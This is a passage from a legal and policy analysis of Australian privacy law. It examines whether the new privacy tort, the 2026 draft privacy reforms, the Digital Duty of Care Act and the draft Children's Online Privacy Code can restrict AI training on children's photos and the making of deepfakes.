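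If a child did win, the remedies could be useful. A court can award damages for emotional distress, and damages for non-economic loss can reach at least A$478,550. It can also order the destruction of material that the defendant obtained or made through the invasion. Such an order would clearly cover a copy of the photo, but whether it would cover a model trained on the photo is open to argument. If it did, it would partly answer HRW's complaint that models cannot forget.

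The first published ruling on the tort, *Kurraba Group v Williams*, came on 7 October 2025. The case involved an alleged "campaign of extortion" and wedding photos published online, according to Thomson Geer's *Privacy law in action* (2025). Judge Judith Gibson of the New South Wales District Court granted a temporary injunction. The lawyers Leder, Austin and colleagues report her view that people intend such photos to be "as private as possible".

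This helps families a little, because it suggests an ordinary personal photo can qualify for protection. But the judge had to decide only whether there was a serious question for trial, and the defendant had allegedly singled out one man, whereas scraping is much less personal. No court appears to have ruled since on whether the tort covers collecting photos for AI training.

Deepfakes fit the tort better. McDonald's paper for the New South Wales Parliament, *NSW privacy law and the new tort of serious invasion of privacy*, includes them among the problems to which the tort may apply. Under the Act, it doesn't matter whether the misused information is true, so a faker cannot avoid liability by saying the picture is false, and someone who puts a girl's face on a naked body has clearly acted on purpose. But the exemption for minors rules out the claim if the faker is a 15-year-old classmate.

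### The postponed reforms and the Digital Duty of Care

Han had predicted that debate on the wider reforms would wait until after the 2025 election. In September 2024, Dreyfus said his department would develop the next tranche "over the coming months". His successor, Michelle Rowland, published a draft nearly two years later, on 31 August 2026, which supports Han's complaint about delay.

The Attorney-General's Department's *Modernising Australia's privacy laws for the digital age* (2026) presents the draft Privacy Amendment (Personal Data Protection) Bill 2026 partly as a response to AI. The bill would introduce the fair and reasonable test whose absence Shoebridge had noted, so that companies could not use personal information "for purposes Australians would never expect". It would also create a right to erasure, which Information Age's *Australians to gain 'right to erasure' under privacy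 reforms* (2026) describes as targeting social media and search engines. Comments closed on 18 September 2026, and the department's consultation page, *Privacy Reform* (2026), described the bill as "subject to further consideration by government".

The fair and reasonable test may be the part most useful to Han. Few parents who post a photo of a toddler expect it to help train an image generator, and the test would protect adults as well as children. It would still fall short of the outright ban HRW wants.

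Parliament moved faster on online safety, passing the Digital Duty of Care Act on 25 November 2026. The Act requires online services to deal with foreseeable harms before they happen. Telecompaper's *Australia passes Digital Duty of Care legislation for online platforms* says it covers social media, gaming, app and AI chatbot providers, among others. They must address risks from their features and tools as well as from content. According to Smalley (2026), in *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms*, they must also assess their risks in writing every year and do more to protect under-18s from pornography and from material on suicide and eating disorders. Stan (2026), in *Australia passes online safety law letting users sue big tech*, reports that fines can reach 5 percent of global revenue and that users can sue platforms.

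The main addition for manipulated images of children is pressure on the services that spread them or provide the tools to make them. Sexual deepfakes of schoolgirls are an obvious foreseeable harm, which a platform full of them would have to address, as would the provider of a chatbot that produces them on request. The right to sue platforms may also help when the person who made the fake is a minor and the privacy tort is unavailable. Non-sexual fakes are a harder case because they would have to count as seriously harmful. HRW wanted to prohibit the manipulation itself, whereas these duties concern how services manage the risk and do not stop developers from collecting the photos.

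## Whether the Code can stop AI training on children's data

The OAIC does not appear to have registered the Code by 1 December 2026, when its project web page, *Children's Online Privacy Code*, still listed registration as a step to complete by 10 December. The latest public text is therefore the OAIC's exposure draft, *Privacy (Children's Online Privacy) Code 2026* (2026), and the final version may differ.

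Companies may also have some time to prepare after the Code is registered. The draft leaves the start date blank, and *OAIC consults on new Children's Online Privacy Code* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mallesons, notes that the Code may take effect later. Either house of Parliament could still disallow it.

### What the draft requires

The draft covers social media, messaging and other internet services that children are likely to use, as the Act requires. The law calls the last group "designated internet services", a broad category that includes websites, streaming and cloud storage. The OAIC added services "primarily concerned with the activities of children", such as family photo-sharing apps and internet-connected baby monitors, even if only adults use them. It exempted internet service providers.

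The rules apply service by service. The OAIC's *Exposure Draft Explanatory Statement* (2026) gives the example of a bank whose pocket money app would be covered while its home loan app would not.

| Subject | Main rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Default settings (section 9) | A service may handle only the children's data it strictly needs, unless the child turns on something extra |
| Best interests (sections 10 and 11) | Collection, use and disclosure must be consistent with the best interests of the child |
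| Consent (sections 11 to 21) | Consent must be specific and lasts at most 12 months; a parent gives it for a child under 15 |
| Destruction (section 32) | A company must destroy a child's data on request, usually within 30 days, with some exceptions |
| Impact assessment (section 38) | A company must assess the privacy risks before it launches a service or significantly changes how it handles children's data |

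A company could not bundle several requests for consent together, or refuse service to a family that declined an optional use of its data.

Neither the draft Code nor its explanatory statement mentions AI, model training or scraping. The closest they come is a child's right to ask whether a company uses the child's data for automated decisions or profiling.

The general rules still restrict AI training by the companies they cover. According to the explanatory statement, "strictly necessary" does not include marketing or "service improvement". A messaging service can deliver messages without training a model on them, so it would have to leave such training off by default.

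Under APP 6, an organisation that collected information for one purpose can use it for a related purpose if the person would reasonably expect this. A company that wants to train a model on data it already holds is likely to rely on this exception. Section 11 of the draft Code removes the exception for children's data and requires both consent and consistency with the child's best interests.

This would be a change from the OAIC's October 2024 guidance on training generative AI, which, unlike the Code, is not binding. The OAIC warned developers that they cannot assume they may use data just because it is public, and that many photos contain sensitive information, which generally requires consent. It left the reasonable-expectation exception available, but advised developers who could not clearly rely on it to seek consent and offer a meaningful way to opt out.

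Section 11 may have a gap, because lawyers describe its consent rule differently. Mallesons says consent is needed for "secondary uses", meaning uses beyond the original purpose. DLA Piper's *Australia exposure draft of Children's Online Privacy Code signals tougher standards* (2026) says consent is generally required, with some exceptions. If Mallesons' narrower reading is right, a company might avoid the consent rule by naming AI training as one of its original purposes. A 12-year-old might then be able to switch on AI training without a parent's agreement, because the explanatory statement says that changing a default setting does not in itself require consent. The company would still have to satisfy the best-interests test.

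The outcome of that test is hard to predict. The explanatory statement tells companies to consider the risk of exploitation, which it defines to include using a child for economic gain. Training a commercial image generator on a child's photo arguably fits that definition. But the statement also says that a company's commercial interests can be compatible with the child's, and the draft only requires a use to be "consistent with" the child's best interests. A developer could argue that training on one ordinary photo does the child no harm.

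### A childcare or school app

Many childcare centres use an app to send parents photos of their child's day. The draft would cover the company behind the app even if no child ever opened it, provided the company is an APP entity, which a small start-up might not be.

To train an image model on the photos, the company would have to get consent from a parent of every identifiable child and take reasonable steps to check that the person was a parent. For a photo of eight toddlers, that means eight families. Each could withdraw consent at any time, and the company would have to ask again within a year. Most companies would probably decide that the photos were not worth the trouble, so in this case the Code could have almost the same effect as a ban.

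Consent is less reassuring when a school chooses the software. The ARC Centre of Excellence for the Digital Child (2026), a national research centre, told the OAIC that schools often trust technology companies without thoroughly assessing them, and parents then trust the schools. It argued that consent is voluntary only if a school offers a meaningful alternative. The Centre also wanted the protections to cover adults who use child-focused services, because a company can collect a child's data through a parent's account.

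The Code would do less for photos on a school's public website. A large private school's website probably counts as a designated internet service, in which case the school would need consent to publish a pupil's picture. State schools are outside the federal Act. In both cases, the Code would bind a stranger who copied the picture only if it covered the stranger's own activities. APP 11 of the Act also requires reasonable steps against unauthorised access, which could mean the app company has to block bulk downloading from family accounts, but this duty would not make a public page private.

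### A social media platform

Melinda Claybaugh, global privacy director of Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, gave evidence to a Senate inquiry into AI in September 2024. She agreed that Meta had trained AI on Australian adults' public posts and photos going back to 2007, unless the users had made them private. She said Meta did not train on the accounts of under-18s, but accepted that it would use photos of children that a parent had posted publicly. Meta let Europeans opt out because of the law there, but did not offer Australians that choice.

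Meta had excluded children's accounts from AI training without an Australian code requiring it, and adults could restrict who saw their posts. The draft Code would make that exclusion a legal obligation unless there was consent and the training met the best-interests test. A 17-year-old could give that consent themselves, but a parent would have to consent for a 14-year-old who still had an account despite Australia's minimum age of 16 for major social media platforms.

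The draft would also change how the law treats photos that parents post of their children. It protects personal information "about a child", whoever supplied it, and Digital Rights Watch's *Submission to the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner* (2026) reads it the same way. A mother does not consent to AI training by posting a picture of her toddler, because consent must be specific and unambiguous. A grandparent or football club that posts the picture usually cannot consent at all.

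A platform, like a scraper, often can't tell which pictures show children without scanning every face. The draft Code requires it to take reasonable steps to find out the age of its users, but not of everyone in their photos. The simplest way to comply may be to exclude all pictures of people from training.

A platform's best legal argument against applying the Code to AI training comes from section 7, which limits the Code to activities that "consist of the provision" of a covered service. Meta could argue that building a general AI model is a separate activity from running Instagram. The explanatory statement gives some support to the opposite view, because it presents section 7 as a way to separate one service from another. It also treats the default rule as restricting marketing, which is not needed to run a service either. If a platform could avoid the Code by calling an extra use a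 separate activity, the default rule would achieve very little. The OAIC could settle the point by listing AI training among its examples.

Timing also limits the protection. The default settings would apply to existing accounts once the Code began, but the draft would not require companies to retrain existing models. It is also unclear whether a platform that already trains on users' posts would need an impact assessment before it changed its practice. In its submission, *Australia's Draft Children's Online Privacy Code* (2026), the children's digital rights organisation 5Rights Foundation asked for assessments when the Code takes effect and periodically afterwards.

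People also lose the Code's protection when they turn 18. Claybaugh could not tell the senators whether Meta used old posts by adults who had opened their accounts as children. A 25-year-old could not use the draft Code's right to destruction to remove pictures posted at 14. Digital Rights Watch proposed that companies delete a child's data when the child turns 16, unless the child agrees to move it to an adult account.

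The Privacy Act still applies to those adults, and to children until the Code begins. It binds Meta because the company does business in Australia. Under the 2024 guidance, the relevant expectations are the ones people had when the company collected their information. Few parents who posted a baby photo in 2010 could have expected it to train a generative model, so Meta's use of old family photos looks open to challenge.

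### A foreign dataset builder

The draft Code would almost certainly not cover LAION's work on LAION-5B. LAION has a website, but it does not run a service that children are likely to use or that mainly concerns their activities. The OAIC has the power to name other APP entities, but has used it only for child-focused online services. It could also name companies that compile AI training data, if the Privacy Act covers them.

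The answer is less clear for a developer that scrapes the web and also runs a chatbot popular with teenagers. The chatbot is probably a covered service, so the Code would protect what teenagers type into it. The Code would also protect children whose photos the developer scraped, but only if training the underlying model is part of providing the chatbot. Collecting those photos would then have to be consistent with the children's best interests. This may be the draft Code's best chance of covering scraping, but the OAIC has not said it intends this.

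The Privacy Act can apply to foreign organisations that carry on business in Australia. In 2021 the OAIC found that Clearview AI, an American company that copied images of faces from the web to build a facial recognition system, had breached Australians' privacy. In 2023 a tribunal agreed that the Act applied, partly because Clearview had collected images from servers in Australia. Scraping can therefore be unlawful without a specific ban.

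LAION's connection with Australia looks weaker. It built its dataset from Common Crawl's index of the web and gave it away, and as a small nonprofit it may fall under the small business exemption. If the Act did apply, some of the entries HRW found would be hard to justify, because a caption that identifies a child as Pitjantjatjara or Tiwi reveals ethnic origin, which the Act treats as sensitive information even on a public page.

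An explicit ban on scraping would make the law clearer but might change little, because the OAIC would have difficulty enforcing it against an organisation with no staff or assets in Australia. It had the same difficulty with Clearview, and in August 2024 it decided not to take further action, although it had no confirmation that the company had complied with the 2021 order.

### What the consultations asked for

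The OAIC says it aims "not to prevent children from engaging in the digital world" but to protect them within it. Han takes a similar view of children's access to information. The OAIC also has a good reason to write general rules, since a ban aimed at today's AI systems could soon be out of date, while a limit on unnecessary uses of data applies to whatever companies build next. Its consultations showed demand for more control. The explanatory statement cites a 2025 YouGov poll, organised by Reset.Tech Australia, in which 92 percent of 1,624 Australians aged 13 to 17 supported a right to erasure.

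However, general rules leave companies to work out what the Code means for AI training, and two submissions on the draft asked the OAIC to address the subject. 5Rights welcomed the draft but wanted it to cover services that affect children indirectly, including AI systems "trained on children's data". This proposal is the closest to HRW's demand because it could cover a developer whose product children never use. But 5Rights asked for the Code's duties to apply to such systems rather than for an outright ban.

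The ARC Centre asked the OAIC to give "further consideration" to companies that share children's information with others or use it to train large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots. Its proposal dealt with services that children use or that relate to their activities, so it would not cover LAION. The Centre also argued that companies using LLMs to process children's information probably could not meet the draft's rules on access, correction and destruction, because a model does not store each child's information as a separate record.

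That seems too broad. A company can keep a child's messages in an ordinary database and delete them on request, even if it uses an LLM to answer them. The problem arises when it trains the model on the messages. The draft does not specify whether a trained model "holds" personal information, so it is unclear whether the right to destruction covers what a model has learned. If it does, the safest way to comply is not to train on children's data at all.

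The Centre also raised a problem that could undo section 11, the draft's main limit on AI training. APP 6 permits some uses without consent that section 11 would prohibit, and a code may not contradict the APPs, so a company might challenge section 11 in court. The OAIC could reasonably reply that a company that obtains consent complies with both APP 6 and the Code. The Centre suggested that the Code instead use a fair and reasonable test, with the child's best interests as one factor. This would be easier to defend but would give developers more room to argue.

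Industry critics wanted a narrower and more flexible Code. *Response by the Centre for Information Policy Leadership to the OAIC's Consultation* (2026) came from CIPL, a think tank funded by a law firm and more than 85 member companies, among others. CIPL had called in 2025 for a best-interests standard like Britain's, and it welcomed the draft's use of the idea. But it wanted best interests to be a guiding principle for the whole service, not a test for each use of data. It also objected that the draft sets no threshold of risk because it does not define when a service is "likely to be accessed by children".

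CIPL's strongest evidence was the British regulator's finding that platforms had improved their default privacy settings and advertising practices under its more flexible code. 5Rights also cited improvements in Britain as evidence that regulation works. The British experience supports having a code, but it doesn't show that a stricter one would work less well. CIPL's approach would probably weaken protection against AI training, because a platform could argue that its service as a whole was good for children without having to justify training on their photos.

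Industry's concern about age checks is harder to dismiss. Privacy World's *Australia's Exposure Draft Children's Online Privacy Code* (2026), a legal analysis for businesses, notes that the checks would extend to people without accounts. A news site might have to estimate the age of a visitor it would otherwise know little about. HWL Ebsworth's *Treat me like a child* says the systems are likely to be complex and possibly costly, and points to the tension in collecting sensitive data to protect privacy. Under the draft, a company that gives every user the protections meant for children does not have to check ages. This option suits services that need little data better than those that depend on targeted advertising.

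In *Privacy (Children's Online Privacy) Code 2026* (2026), the Australian Human Rights Commission also raised concerns about age checks, but its only formal recommendation was to enact the Code. It noted that some methods estimate age from a person's photos, contacts and activity, and that the technology has been less accurate for women and people from racialised groups. It also feared that separate online spaces for children and adults could restrict what teenagers learn about politics and public life.

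Neither the Commission nor Digital Rights Watch raised AI training, but the Commission asked the government to add a fair and reasonable test to the Privacy Act itself, as the draft bill of August 2026 would do. Such a test could also apply to developers that are subject to the Act but not covered by the Code.
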